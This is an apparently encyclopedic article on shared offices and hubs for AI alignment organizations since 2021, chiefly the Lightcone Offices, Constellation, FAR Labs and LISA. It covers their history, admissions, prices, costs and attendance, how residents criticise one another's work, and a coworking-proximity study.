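# Shared offices and hubs for new AI alignment organizations since 2022

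## What the hubs are and how they came about

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Alignment is the part of it that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Small organizations do a good deal of this work, and since 2021 many of them have worked from a few hubs, which are shared offices that admit people and groups because they work on AI safety. Hubs also offer events, introductions or programmes. The main ones today are Constellation and FAR Labs, both in Berkeley, California, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). The earliest, the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, closed in March 2023.

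The hubs offer much the same facilities as commercial coworking spaces. Lightcone began in rooms rented from WeWork, a coworking company, and FAR Labs advertises adjustable desks, call booths, fast internet and catered meals on its *Programs* page. But WeWork rents to anyone who pays, while FAR AI, the research organization behind FAR Labs, requires members to be actively working on AI safety or something close to it, such as advocacy or fundraising for the field. A university department also selects its people, but it employs them, teaches students and answers to a university. A hub employs hardly any of the researchers inside it, and each tenant keeps its own budget, staff and research agenda.

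An organization's own office differs from a hub because one employer decides who sits there and what they work on. The distinction is not always clear. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, experimented in 2025 with offering coworking space in its new London office. A hub may also depend heavily on a few anchor organizations, which are tenants large enough to supply a steady share of its members. FAR Labs has four anchor organizations, and FAR AI is itself one of the residents.

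The hubs developed within the network around effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. EA supplied many of the alignment field's early funders and staff. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker from that network, helped fund Lightcone, Constellation and LISA. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its earlier grants carry its old name.

### Why young groups wanted a shared office

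LISA's founding team, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, wrote the fullest case for a hub, which begins with a shortage of jobs. Universities, AI companies and government laboratories pursue only some of the research that the field might need, and they have few openings. Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, which are funded programmes of weeks or months in which they do research or related work under a mentor. MATS, one of the larger fellowships, pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. Even strong MATS graduates, and people with a closely related doctorate, often struggle to find a job in AI safety.

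Some researchers carry on with individual grants. Fox and colleagues think that researchers who work alone get less done, partly because nobody around them challenges their ideas. Starting an organization is harder still without a large network, because founders tend to find co-founders and first hires through people they know. A new group also has to set up a legal entity before it can take a grant as an organization. Otherwise, it can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status, usually for a percentage fee.

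The other arguments for hubs concern daily life in an office. A researcher may want help installing a software package, or ten minutes of criticism of a new idea, and is unlikely to find either in an ordinary coworking space. Security concerns also make a room full of strangers a poor place for some research conversations. Very small groups have trouble attracting well-known speakers on their own, but several groups sharing an office can do it. LISA's early speakers included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

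The people who made this case were also raising money for an office, and they argued from experience, without comparing groups inside and outside a hub. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, one tenant reports that its first full-time research hire was a graduate of ARENA, a training course in the engineering side of alignment, whom the writer had first met in the office. That is a single example, published by the hub itself, and the tenant might have found the same person anyway. It is much harder to observe what would have happened without a hub than to observe who met there. As Lightcone prepared to close the Lightcone Offices, Ben Pace, who had helped to run them, wrote that he thought few new projects had come out of collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together.

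### The sequence, 2021 to 2023

The Lightcone Offices were opened as a prototype in August 2021 by a team that had until then mainly run LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. The team wanted to find out whether people wanted an office at all, so it used WeWork rooms that it could have ready in three weeks. On 1 October 2021, the team's head, Oliver Habryka, announced that it would now call itself Lightcone Infrastructure, with the office as one of several projects beyond the website.

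A member of the team described success over the next five to ten years as a hub of perhaps 500 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, with growing hubs of 50 to 200 in other cities. The team member was replying to a reader whose friend was hesitating to leave a finance job for AI safety because whichever organization he joined would make him move to the Bay. The team member conceded the point but described a chicken-and-egg problem, since Berkeley already had several organizations that could fill an office, while elsewhere somebody would first have to find founders and help them get started.

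Constellation was running within months of Lightcone. *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* (Jack R and billzito, 2021), a job advertisement dated 29 November 2021, describes it as a shared office that Redwood Research, an applied alignment group, created so that organizations concerned with humanity's long-term future could share knowledge and work together. Berkeley therefore had two hubs before 2022, and Redwood later expanded Constellation.

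Lightcone's offices also filled up. More than 100 people had near-permanent access, and the team estimated that 500 to 600 had used the offices, including guests and people who came only for parties. FAR AI, which started in July 2022, made the offices its base.

In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest EA donors, and a Lightcone reply in the forum thread *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* lists the FTX Future Fund among its 2022 funders. On 26 January 2023 Lightcone told its members that it would close the offices, which cost about $70,000 a month in rent alone. Their last day was 24 March 2023. Habryka had lost much of his trust in the wider community the offices served. His doubts began before FTX collapsed and deepened afterward.

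FAR Labs opened in the same month, also in Berkeley, and some of Lightcone's tenants moved straight there. Lightcone had counted three organizations with their main office on its premises: FAR AI; AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI and surveys experts about it; and Encultured, a start-up. FAR AI organized the new space. AI Impacts (2023) announced in its January to March newsletter that it had recently moved to an office shared with FAR AI and others, and thanked Lightcone for hosting it over the previous year and a half, so it probably moved there directly. MATS scholars had worked from Lightcone for about ten weeks at a time, and by December MATS also had a place at FAR Labs. Encultured was not among the residents FAR AI named that month.

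So at least two of the three organizations moved from Lightcone's office to FAR Labs, which was run by a former Lightcone tenant. About half a year after opening, FAR Labs had grown to roughly 30 members. Even if all of them had come from Lightcone, most of the people with regular access to the Lightcone office would have had to work elsewhere.

LISA opened in London in September 2023. At the end of that month, Lightcone Infrastructure began taking bookings for Lighthaven, a renovated campus of seven buildings in Berkeley. The team had planned to move the offices there but decided against it. Lighthaven mostly hosts conferences and programmes and has only about 10 to 20 permanent residents, including the Lightcone team, so it is closer to an event venue than to a hub.

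### Constellation

Constellation came out of Redwood Research, then led by Nate Thomas as chief executive, Buck Shlegeris as chief technology officer and Bill Zito as chief operating officer. Its first regular users included staff from the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an older alignment organization) and Open Philanthropy. By May 2023, people from roughly 20 organizations worked there, including some Open Philanthropy staff, according to Good Ventures' grant record *Constellation* (2023). Constellation was then legally a project of Redwood but is now a separate non-profit. Thomas moved from Redwood to run it and has since stepped down. The interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, previously led its events and coordination team and has worked at Coefficient Giving.

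The non-profit, which calls itself Constellation Institute, now does much more than provide an office. It says it aims to place people in important jobs, help founders launch organizations, help existing organizations grow, and bring the field together. Its programmes include the Astra Fellowship for emerging researchers, a three-month residency for generalists, and an incubator, which helps people start organizations. (A founder residency is narrower and houses founding teams for a fixed term.) Of the 33 staff it lists, eight run research programmes and two work on incubation, growth and placing talent.

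Constellation's current size is hard to determine. The Impact Job's *Constellation Institute*, an undated employer profile in Constellation's own words, gives the best figure, reporting that the workspace hosts over 200 people per week. This count can include short-term visitors, so it can't be compared directly with a membership count. Even so, Constellation looks like the largest of the three.

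### FAR Labs

FAR AI, led by chief executive Adam Gleave and chief operating officer Karl Berzins, was less than a year old when it opened FAR Labs. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, from autumn 2023, lists as its first aim a place to do great work with few distractions, followed by a warm and intellectually lively culture and collaboration with people outside the office. FAR Labs had spent its first six months on the space, food and equipment, and planned to offer members training in 2024, including help with building and scaling teams.

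FAR Labs accepts independent researchers but gives priority to organizations. When it was announced, it hoped to add one to three more organizations and reach 40 to 50 members in total. It quickly reached the lower figure. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) puts the membership at about 40 in December and lists FAR AI, AI Impacts and MATS as residents, alongside several independent researchers. A later job advertisement, *Co-working Space Manager*, puts it at over 40. FAR Labs has apparently stayed close to the size it planned in its first year, while FAR AI has added research, workshops and grantmaking alongside it.

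### LISA and the case for London

LISA grew out of MATS. Its co-founders include Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who co-direct MATS, and Mike Brozowski, who had managed MATS's London operations. Smith had earlier worked in operations at Lightcone Infrastructure. James Fox, then finishing an Oxford doctorate on technical AI safety, became research director. The first tenants were Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour; Leap Labs, a start-up that studies how models work internally; BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety; ARENA; and the extension phase of MATS, in which selected scholars continue their projects.

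Fox and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing London. They described it as the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Many capable researchers and engineers there wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California, because of visas, partners, family or culture. The British government had hosted the first AI safety summit and set up an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and ministries and researchers were within half an hour of one another. Visitors from the rest of Europe could reach the city easily. Immigration rules were easier than in the United States, and regular cohorts of fellows were already coming to London as a result.

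The point about people who cannot move is probably the strongest, because a larger office in Berkeley could never help them. Lightcone's reader had made the same complaint two years earlier. By 2023 the chicken-and-egg problem had also eased, because the fellowships were steadily producing people who needed desks.

The benefit of being close to the AI companies is more mixed, because they can hire away a hub's best residents. Fox and colleagues counted such moves as a success, reasoning that the researchers would still be working on safety. They also responded to the worry that the government's new institute made LISA redundant, arguing that the institute evaluates the most advanced models while LISA houses fundamental research. The two overlap more than this suggests, since Apollo, one of LISA's first tenants, is a partner of the institute, but that hardly makes a shared office unnecessary.

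LISA has been a registered charity since 14 January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry. Its six trustees include Kidd and Gleave of FAR AI, who heads a Berkeley hub. Among other ties between the hubs, Henry Sleight, who sat on LISA's first advisory board and built up the MATS programme in London, now works at Constellation.

In a funding appeal, LISA budgeted for an office with room for 120 researchers. This is the closest available figure for size, but it is planned capacity, not occupancy. A later LISA strategy overview still lists Apollo, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact as tenants, along with five programmes for new researchers (MATS, ARENA, LASR, PIBBSS and Pivotal).

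## How a shared office admits, houses and charges its members

Tenants usually apply to the hub, which judges them mainly on their work. Price matters less than in a commercial office, because the hubs try to charge roughly what the space costs them, or less. An organization can apply for its whole staff, a researcher can apply alone, and a visitor can come for a few days or a few months. Some people don't need to apply, because a fellowship that works from the building has already selected them.

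### Getting a place

According to its *Programs* page, Constellation offers ongoing access to "established individuals and organizations in our network" whose work fits its mission and would benefit from being close to the people there. Anyone Constellation doesn't yet know therefore has to become known to it first, for example through a short visit. Constellation accepts visitors from AI safety and security, as well as experienced professionals from other industries who are interested in contributing.

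Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* describes a longer way in, a three-to-six-month programme that takes a new cohort every quarter. Applicants must already work full-time on AI safety or something close to it. When Constellation opened a round in May 2025, it aimed the programme at people who had not spent much time in the office. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in a testimonial on Constellation's site that without the fellowship he probably wouldn't have moved there long-term or joined Redwood, at least not within the following year.

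Constellation's staff both recruit and select its members. Its job advertisement *Program Manager, Hosting* describes a manager who finds candidates through direct outreach, community networks and contacts at key organizations, then designs the selection process and judges applicants' technical depth. The entry-level post described in Constellation's *Program Coordinator (UX)*, from mid-2026, includes helping to evaluate membership applications for fit and theory of change, meaning the applicant's account of how the work would do good. Anyone who applies unprompted is therefore competing with people the staff have already sought out. In the 2023 round, Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* page said applicants would get a first answer within about a week.

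LISA has four types of member: affiliates, visitors, residents and organizations. Affiliates can attend talks, workshops and other events. LISA expected many applicants to be researchers from the United States or Europe who needed a desk in London for a short time, or experts based in Britain who would come in once or twice a week. It was also willing to consider people in law, politics and other non-technical work.

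Residents face stricter requirements. Fox and colleagues planned to admit mostly people who showed humility and curiosity and had a record of good AI safety research or, failing that, a convincing reference. They ask for references from MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers in industry. A newcomer without publications therefore needs a sponsor LISA trusts, and MATS alumni are more likely to have one. LISA's general criteria are alignment with its mission, research competence and cultural fit. Cultural fit is the vaguest of these, and at Lightcone, Habryka regretted giving in to social pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people.

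In its funding appeal, LISA put its research director, its operations director and an advisory board of member organizations' leaders in charge of new applications. These leaders know the technical work well enough to judge it, and they have to share an office with whomever they admit. But they may also compete with an applicant for staff and grants, or prefer research that resembles their own. Fox and colleagues also asked the board to make sure that existing tenants felt heard and wanted to stay. Letting the current tenants' representatives help decide admissions seems reasonable for a small office, though an applicant with an unpopular research agenda might want an outsider to take part in the decision. By early 2025, LISA had made coordinating admissions part of the chief executive's job.

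Both individuals and organizations can apply to FAR AI to join FAR Labs. When FAR AI first invited applications, it wanted one to three organizations and had room for perhaps a handful of independent members.

A hub that hosts a fellowship accepts people whom somebody else picked. Constellation's *Recruiter*, another job advertisement, lists MATS and Anthropic Fellows among the outside programmes Constellation works with. Pace had doubts about this kind of arrangement at Lightcone, which hosted MATS scholars, because the office spent a lot on each person relative to how well the team got to know them. He would have preferred to meet people at a workshop of about four days and then invest in a smaller number of the best.

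### Desks, meals and events

Members of all three hubs get workspace, meeting rooms or call booths, and lunch and dinner. Fox and colleagues offered LISA's residents private or open-plan desks with monitors, 24-hour access, social events, and help with immigration and accommodation. FAR Labs has a room for events of up to 50 people, according to FAR AI's *Programs* page.

Constellation gives its visiting fellows the most support. It pays for their travel and their housing in Berkeley, guides foreign applicants through the visa process, and gives fellows 24-hour office access. It doesn't pay a stipend, so most fellows need a salary or grant from elsewhere, although Constellation may arrange a paid residency for someone who can't afford to come. Fellows set their own hours and have no required activities, but Constellation expects them in the office at least three days a week on average. It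 considers working in person with over 100 researchers one of the main benefits, and sees shared meals as a natural time for fellows and residents to discuss research.

Events bring in people who don't have desks. LISA's calendar on Luma, an events website, includes a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill that more than 120 people signed up for, a talk on automating research into AI control, and a hackathon that BlueDot Impact helped organize. Staff also make introductions. Constellation's hosting manager is supposed to help each visitor individually to meet useful people, which a commercial landlord would be unlikely to do.

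This takes many employees. Constellation advertised on the jobs site Built In for someone to manage about 11 to 15 people in IT, security, facilities and catering alone. LISA had five full-time staff in total in early 2025.

Some people can work at a hub through their employer without becoming members. Mox, a community space and incubator in San Francisco, lets staff of partner organizations work there free twice a month. The partners include FAR AI and Redwood Research, which have staff in Berkeley.

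### What members pay

LISA has published the clearest prices. Its *Hot desk* page lists an unassigned desk at £30 a day, £120 a week or £450 a month, including VAT. A week costs as much as four single days and a month as much as fifteen, so the monthly rate only makes sense for someone who comes in most of the time.

Not everyone pays this. Fox and colleagues hosted a limited number of short-term visitors free and charged long-term residents different rates according to their circumstances. They asked researchers who couldn't pay at all to get in touch anyway. The price list likewise mentions a possible discount for anyone whose finances would get in the way of leading AI safety research. LISA decides case by case and has not published a scale.

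Even the full hot-desk price probably doesn't cover the cost of a place. LISA budgeted $1.22 million a year for staff wages and minimal office functions in an office for 120 researchers, or about $10,000 each (£8,000 at the exchange rate LISA used). A hot desk paid for monthly costs £5,400 a year. Removing 20% VAT leaves about £4,500, a little over half the cost of a place. The comparison is rough because hot-desk users share desks, so LISA can sell more memberships than it has seats.

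The discounts were expected to cost nearly as much as the basic office. LISA's next budget tier added subsidized space for individuals and new organizations, which raised the total to $2.28 million, or $19,000 per researcher. Grants, including the £1,268,000 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), help cover the shortfall.

LISA's accounts don't yet show how much its members contribute. Safe AI London Ltd, the company behind LISA, has filed accounts for its first year, to 30 June 2024, according to Endole, a company-data site. Endole lists turnover below £1 million and fewer than ten staff, but doesn't separate desk fees from grants. The next accounts were due by 31 March 2026. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* page still marked the charity as recently registered after a new trustee joined that month.

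FAR Labs hosts visitors free for up to four weeks and prices longer memberships to cover its operating costs. In its first months it ran at cost or at a slight loss, and FAR AI wanted members' fees to eventually pay for the whole office. Constellation's *Programs* page lists no price for ongoing access.

| | Constellation | LISA | FAR Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term places | Established people and groups in its network | Residents with a research record or strong reference; organizations | Individuals and organizations working on AI safety or close to it |
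| Who decides | Constellation's staff | Directors and an advisory board of member-organization leaders, in the founding plan | FAR AI |
| Short stays | Visits, plus a fellowship of 3 to 6 months | Visiting membership | Visits of up to four weeks |
| What visitors pay | Nothing for fellows, who also get housing and travel | Nothing for a limited number; hot desks cost £30 a day | Nothing |
| What long-term members pay | No published price | £450 a month for a hot desk; other rates vary with circumstances | Enough to cover operating costs; no published price |
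| Size | Over 200 people a week | Planned capacity of 120 researchers | Over 40 members |

A private office costs more than a hot desk. Mox charges from $3,200 a month for a four-person office, plus $800 for each additional person. LISA charges about $570 a month, at the exchange rate in its budget, for a hot desk, which comes without a private room or fixed seat.

### What the Lightcone Offices cost

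The best record of what a hub spends comes from Lightcone's offices, which have closed. Lightcone paid $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors, a total of $110,000 a month, or $1.32 million a year. It guessed that its core staff also spent $75,000 worth of time on the offices each year. That brings the total to about $1.4 million a year, of which rent was 60% and food and drink 30%.

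A comment under the closing announcement put the cost at $2.22 million a year. The commenter had treated the $75,000 yearly cost as monthly, which gave a total of $185,000 a month instead of about $116,000. Another commenter used the mistaken figure when arguing about whether the office was worth having, and claimed that $185,000 a month could support 50 people in Europe who would not otherwise be doing this work. He assumed that Lightcone had 30 full-time workers who would each lose a third of their productivity without the office, so the money was buying only ten people's worth of work.

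With the correct cost, his assumptions support about 31 people in Europe. That is still about three times as many as ten, but the 30 workers are also a guess. Lightcone gave more than 100 people near-permanent access. If 100 of them had worked there full-time and would have been a third less productive elsewhere, the office would have added about 33 people's worth of work, making the two options almost equal. Many of them surely came less often. The comparison depends almost entirely on how much more people got done at Lightcone, which nobody measured.

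The cost per user depends just as heavily on who counts as a user. Dividing Lightcone's spending for a year by 100 regular members gives about $14,000 each, and the actual figure is somewhat lower because there were more than 100. This is between LISA's two budget figures of $10,000 and $19,000, but those are plans for a full office, while Lightcone's figure is based on what it spent.

Another measure is the cost per person who ever came. The offices ran for about a year and a half, so at a steady rate they would have cost about $2.1 million, or $3,500 to $4,200 for each of the 500 to 600 users Lightcone estimated. Actual spending was probably lower, since the offices filled up gradually. The per-person figure is also a poor measure of the cost of supporting a researcher, because it counts a guest who came to one party the same as someone who worked there every day. Lightcone's estimate included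 200 to 300 people it added for guests, parties and periods outside its 2022 visitor graph. Without them, there were about 300 users, and the cost per person would be closer to $7,000.

### How many people use the offices

Members opened Lightcone's doors with keycards, which let it count the different cardholders who came each week in 2022. It estimated that the true number of people was 30 to 50% higher because guests had no cards. None of the other hubs has published such a count.

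Constellation gives weekly attendance figures in its job advertisements. Its *Site Operations Lead* reports over 100 people a week on four floors of a building in downtown Berkeley, while another version gives the same attendance on five floors; both are undated. The advertisement for a hosting manager also gives over 100, and it probably dates from the end of 2024 or later because it includes a total for visiting fellows that year. By mid-2026, Constellation had changed the figure to over 200 in its advertisement for a coordinator and in its *Expression of Interest*, an open call for programme staff. The surrounding text is almost the same, so the change was evidently deliberate.

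Attendance has grown, but it may not have doubled, because "over 100" could mean 180. The figures also don't show how many people come every day. More than 100 visiting fellows spent at least three months at Constellation in 2024, so temporary members may well make up a large share of the people there in a typical week.

LISA has published its planned capacity but not its attendance. In early 2025 the office also housed Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations, and individual researchers from more than 50 other organizations and universities. Some of these researchers worked remotely for employers that had no desk for them nearby, and used LISA instead of a home office. Early examples had ties to the University of Edinburgh, the Canadian institute MILA and Anthropic.

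### How tenancies end

Constellation limits visiting fellows to six months in any two years, and has processes for members who arrive and those who leave. LISA planned to review residents' work regularly and consider whether the office was still the best place for it.

Growth is harder to plan for, because a tenant that hires quickly will need more desks than a hub can spare, and the hub then loses a large part of its membership at once when that tenant leaves. When FAR Labs had about 30 members, most of them came from four anchor organizations. If the four were equal in size, losing one would have emptied up to a quarter of the occupied desks. An operator's own staff can also crowd a hub. FAR AI had more than 30 staff, according to its *Co-working Space Manager* advertisement, when FAR Labs had just over 40 members. Some of the staff may have worked elsewhere, but if most of them worked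 at FAR Labs, outside groups can't have had much of the space.

LISA responded to the same pressure by looking for a bigger building. Fox and colleagues wrote that it planned to move partly because its member organizations' needs were growing. The company's first registered address, which it kept until March 2024, was in Techspace, a commercial coworking site on Commercial Road in east London. By early 2025 the office was near Old Street. Like Lightcone, LISA seems to have started in space that it could take quickly and leave easily.

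A hub can also close while its tenants still want it. Lightcone gave its members eight weeks' notice. Before announcing the closure, Pace spoke for about 45 minutes each with the heads of the three resident organizations and 13 individual members. He judged the notice long enough to avoid disrupting any MATS mentorships and to let the organizations make new plans. Someone from the Lightcone team later wrote that cost had little to do with the decision and that Open Philanthropy would probably have kept paying.

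The tenants could have stayed in the same rooms by renting from WeWork, which charged $1,000 to $6,000 a month for an office there, depending on the number of desks. Pace offered to introduce them. They would have kept the furniture but lost what the hub had added, which was mainly the free meals, the guests and the other members.

A tenant may leave a hub over confidentiality before it outgrows the space. A hub keeps strangers out, but people from competing organizations share it. Constellation's users come from nonprofits, universities, government and AI companies. LISA has housed Apollo, which tests AI companies' models, in the same office as researchers affiliated with Anthropic and Conjecture, another AI company. A group that is testing an unreleased model, or negotiating with a company over what it may publish, can't discuss this freely at an open-plan desk. It can rent a closed room,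 and Mox recommends its private offices to teams that need to protect intellectual property. But the more of its work a group has to do in private, the less it gains from having neighbours, and at some point an office of its own makes more sense.

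## Criticism and advice among residents

Residents of a hub review one another's work informally. They comment on drafts, give short talks to hear colleagues' objections, and ask a neighbour to look for flaws in an idea before spending months on it, a practice known in the field as red-teaming. The heads of small groups also ask each other whom to hire and what to work on next. All of this is peer review only in a loose sense, since the term strictly means refereeing, in which a journal or conference uses experts' reports to decide whether to accept a paper.

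Judging by what they have published about themselves, none of the three main hubs formally reviews its members' research. They assess applicants, but members don't need approval to publish a paper. A founder residency may review its teams in month four, but that review assesses each team as an organization. At Lightcone, Pace thought an office gave its operators little room to raise the standard of argument, because they had mostly promised to provide members with a basic resource and then not interfere.

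### Talks and meetings

According to MATS's retrospective on its April to July 2024 extension phase, its London staff started LISA's weekly lightning talks, a Tuesday series of short presentations, and then handed the series over to LISA. The speakers were fellows, MATS staff and others in the office. On Thursdays LISA hosted talks by Apollo, BlueDot Impact and outside visitors. The Tuesday talks were probably the better place for criticism, since a fellow halfway through a project can still act on an objection, while a visiting speaker has often finished the work.

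Of the 36 fellows in that extension, 45% chose LISA, 11% chose FAR Labs and the rest worked remotely. Among those who chose LISA, 58% used the office regularly, 25% came less often, and 17% came rarely or never. MATS doesn't report how many fellows attended the talks or whether anyone changed a project because of one. In 2024, the programme director of PIBBSS, another fellowship that has worked from LISA, also drew on researchers in the building for semi-regular sessions, which some fellows reported were very valuable.

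FAR Labs offers lightning talks, lunch-and-learn sessions and workshops, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*, and hosts a weekly seminar. The *FAR Seminar* page lists speakers, titles and dates. In October 2025, for example, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo asked whether developers can simply train models not to scheme. Outsiders cannot learn from the page what the audience objected to.

Constellation also has a weekly seminar and occasionally holds whole days of discussion. The programme for one, *Unsupervised Learning* (2025), combined lightning talks with group discussions and made every session optional so that people could leave for one-to-one conversations. In its invitation to a later edition, Constellation welcomed "thoughtful critics" and challenging questions. Some of its talks leave a lot of time for questions. When Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic spoke there in December 2025 about how human-like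 an aligned AI needs to be, he planned to talk for about 20 minutes and take questions for the rest of the hour. He expected the recording to go on Slack and also published a transcript.

Constellation's offer to visiting fellows is vaguer. In 2023 it promised them "opportunities to receive feedback on research", and *Visiting Fellow*, a listing for a round that closed in October 2025, has nearly the same wording. Constellation doesn't say in either place who gives the feedback, how often, or whether anyone reads a full draft.

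LISA came closest to planning a formal system for criticism and advice. Fox and colleagues wanted its research fellows to attend "biweekly" meetings, presumably once a fortnight, with the research director for criticism and mentoring, and to report their progress every three months. But the fellowship depended on LISA raising enough money for the most expensive of the three budget tiers in its funding appeal. That tier was $3.74 million a year and assumed ten fellows at about $100,000 each.

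Whether these meetings took place is unclear. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant to LISA, worth about $1.6 million at the exchange rate in the appeal, would not have covered that tier for a year on its own. Fox, who was to run the meetings, has since left. He now leads the AI safety science programme at a philanthropic funder, according to Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox*. Any meetings that did happen would have been closer to doctoral supervision than to peer review, because the research director would have been both critic and mentor.

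The most regular criticism documented at LISA came from people whose job was to give it. MATS employed two full-time research managers in London in 2024, who held weekly meetings with fellows, helped with conference papers and talked through technical ideas. One fellow credited his manager with helping him get from "stupid/crackpot ideas" to solid results. MATS also had alumni and contractors evaluate each applicant's research plan before the extension, and it accepted 36 of 50 applicants. This was a formal review, but the fellowship ran it, and it took place before the work was finished.

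### How this differs from refereeing

A resident who reviews a neighbour's paper may be the author's friend, hope to work for the author, or depend on the same funder, whereas a journal editor tries to choose referees with no stake in the paper. This is especially awkward at FAR Labs, where a member who criticizes a FAR AI paper is criticizing the landlord's work. Subsidies may also make residents more deferential. Lightcone charges for most things at Lighthaven, and found the social dynamics there "a lot less weird and sycophantic" than at its earlier offices. By that reasoning, a resident who pays full price is freer to be blunt than one with a discounted desk.

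Referees are also usually anonymous to the author. That matters most for junior people, who can tell a senior researcher that a paper is wrong without worrying about their next job. Residents who criticize each other's work over lunch don't have this protection. One person Pace interviewed at Lightcone often couldn't tell whether newcomers were interested in some research or were trying to learn what the community rewarded, because they asked much the same questions in both cases. But a named critic is easier to question, since the author can ask what an objection means, answer it, and find out within a minute whether the answer works.

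Hubs offer more expert criticism than large machine-learning conferences, at least in narrow subjects. A conference needs reviewers for thousands of papers, and some reviewers will know little about, say, deceptive behaviour in AI models. At LISA, a researcher writing on that subject could ask someone from Apollo. But colleagues at a hub may share the researcher's assumptions and so miss the same mistakes.

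Neighbours in a shared office also answer much sooner than referees, often on the day the author asks, so they can stop a bad experiment before it is run. Referees can still stop a bad paper from being published, but their decisions can take months. Fellows in the 2024 extension who wanted to submit to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had to do so by 22 May, and the conference announced its decisions in September, after the fellowship had ended.

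Criticism given in conversation leaves no record. If a LISA resident finds a serious flaw over lunch and the author ignores it, later readers cannot know. A funder also cannot tell whether other residents tried hard to find flaws in a draft or just praised it politely. Readers of a journal article, by contrast, know that somebody outside the author's circle examined it, and some machine-learning conferences publish their reviews.

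Many residents discuss their work with colleagues and then submit it to outside reviewers. MATS reports that 75% of its extension fellows published results in some form, including blog posts and code. It also gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed work, but describes it once as a share of those who published and once as a share of the whole cohort. The share of the cohort with a peer-reviewed paper would be about 43% under the first description and 57% under the second. Neither figure is precise, because the follow-up survey reached only 18 of the 36 fellows.

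### What the coworking study found

The best test of whether sitting close together helps comes from ordinary technology start-ups. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied 251 start-ups that rented rooms in one of the largest technology coworking buildings in the United States between August 2014 and January 2017. They checked 10,840 pairs of start-ups on the same floor to see whether one adopted a web technology, such as an analytics or error-tracking tool, that the other already used. They took this as a sign that knowledge had passed between the two.

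Similar companies often choose to sit together, which would make neighbours look influential even if they never spoke. The study avoids much of this problem because the start-ups didn't pick their rooms. About 35% of them left each year, and the building's managers gave the vacant rooms to the next start-ups on a waiting list, with priority for technology companies and local firms. The assignment was not random, but Roche and colleagues found that the characteristics two start-ups shared did not predict how close together their rooms were.

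They wrote their main comparison as:

Y_ij = β Close_ij + X_ij + θ_i + φ_j + η

Y_ij records whether start-up i adopted a technology that start-up j already had. Close_ij is 1 if their rooms were within a 20-metre walk of each other, or about two offices apart, and 0 otherwise. X_ij covers what the pair had in common, such as industry and the technologies they already shared. θ_i and φ_j control for anything fixed about each start-up and its room, and η is the unexplained remainder. β measures how much more a start-up copied from nearby start-ups than from those further away.

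The estimate was 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 5 points. Roche and colleagues also shuffled closeness at random 1,000 times, and only two of the shuffles produced a larger effect than the real floor plan. Beyond 20 metres the effect disappeared, and companies on the same floor influenced each other no more than companies on different floors. However, the effect reached about 30 metres if the route between two rooms passed through a kitchen or other common area.

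Closeness mattered most when a company had many tools to choose from or was entering a category new to it, and made no difference when there were few options. It also mattered more for dissimilar companies, with neighbours in different markets gaining 3.7 points from being close and those in similar markets about 1.4. The building held a lunch every Friday for about 250 people, and close neighbours were more likely to attend the same ones. Dissimilar companies were less likely to attend together, but learned the most from each other when they did. This is an argument for having hub staff make introductions, as Constellation does, since people left to themselves tend to sit with those they resemble.

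Roche and colleagues also found that start-ups with a moderately varied set of neighbours were the most likely to raise money, but only if they came to the lunches. This is weaker evidence than the result about rooms, because founders chose whether to attend the lunches, and those who enjoy meeting strangers may also be better at persuading investors.

The paper also illustrates the delay that refereeing can bring and the value of a public record. *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* called the assignment of rooms random in a draft from December 2020 (Roche, Oettl and Catalini 2020) and still did in 2022 (Roche, Oettl and Catalini 2022). The version that *Management Science* accepted in August 2023 calls it "exogenous", meaning that the start-ups' own choices did not determine it, and explains the waiting list. That version reached print four years after the early draft (Roche, Oettl and Catalini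 2024). A referee may or may not have asked for the more careful word, but anyone can compare the versions and see the change.

The study provides only limited evidence about AI safety hubs. It compared rooms inside one building and included no start-ups outside it, so it can't show that joining a hub is better than working elsewhere. It does suggest that a hub's size can overstate how many people influence each resident. Constellation has occupied at least four floors, but if these results hold there, most people in the hub would influence a given resident no more than someone on another floor would. The study also excluded the ground floor, where individuals used hot desks, so its results may not apply to the many individual members who rent hot desks at LISA.

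The study's outcome is also hard to apply to research. Copying a neighbour's error-tracking software is easy, visible and usually harmless, but research groups want to know whether a neighbour's criticism made their work more correct. Adopting the neighbour's method could just as easily make it worse. Hubs also select people for a shared purpose, while the study found the biggest gains between dissimilar companies. Roche and colleagues note that they studied a single building, mostly digital companies, and one kind of decision.

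### What residents report

Pace had a more discouraging experience at Lightcone, where he saw few new projects come out of collaborations except between people with a long history together. He had hoped that residents would invest in one another, and concluded that they mostly didn't. He named some exceptions, including Alex Mennen's maths talks, John Wentworth's sessions on framing problems, and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how a trained system comes to have values. He tentatively suggested that this was because an office covers only part of people's lives and most residents had no great ambitions for themselves or each other.

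Pace was well placed to notice new projects, especially after interviewing residents. But that measure is demanding and misses smaller benefits, such as two residents spending an hour improving each other's experiments. According to Lightcone's announcement, he also learned from the interviews about good effects he hadn't known of, though he didn't list them.

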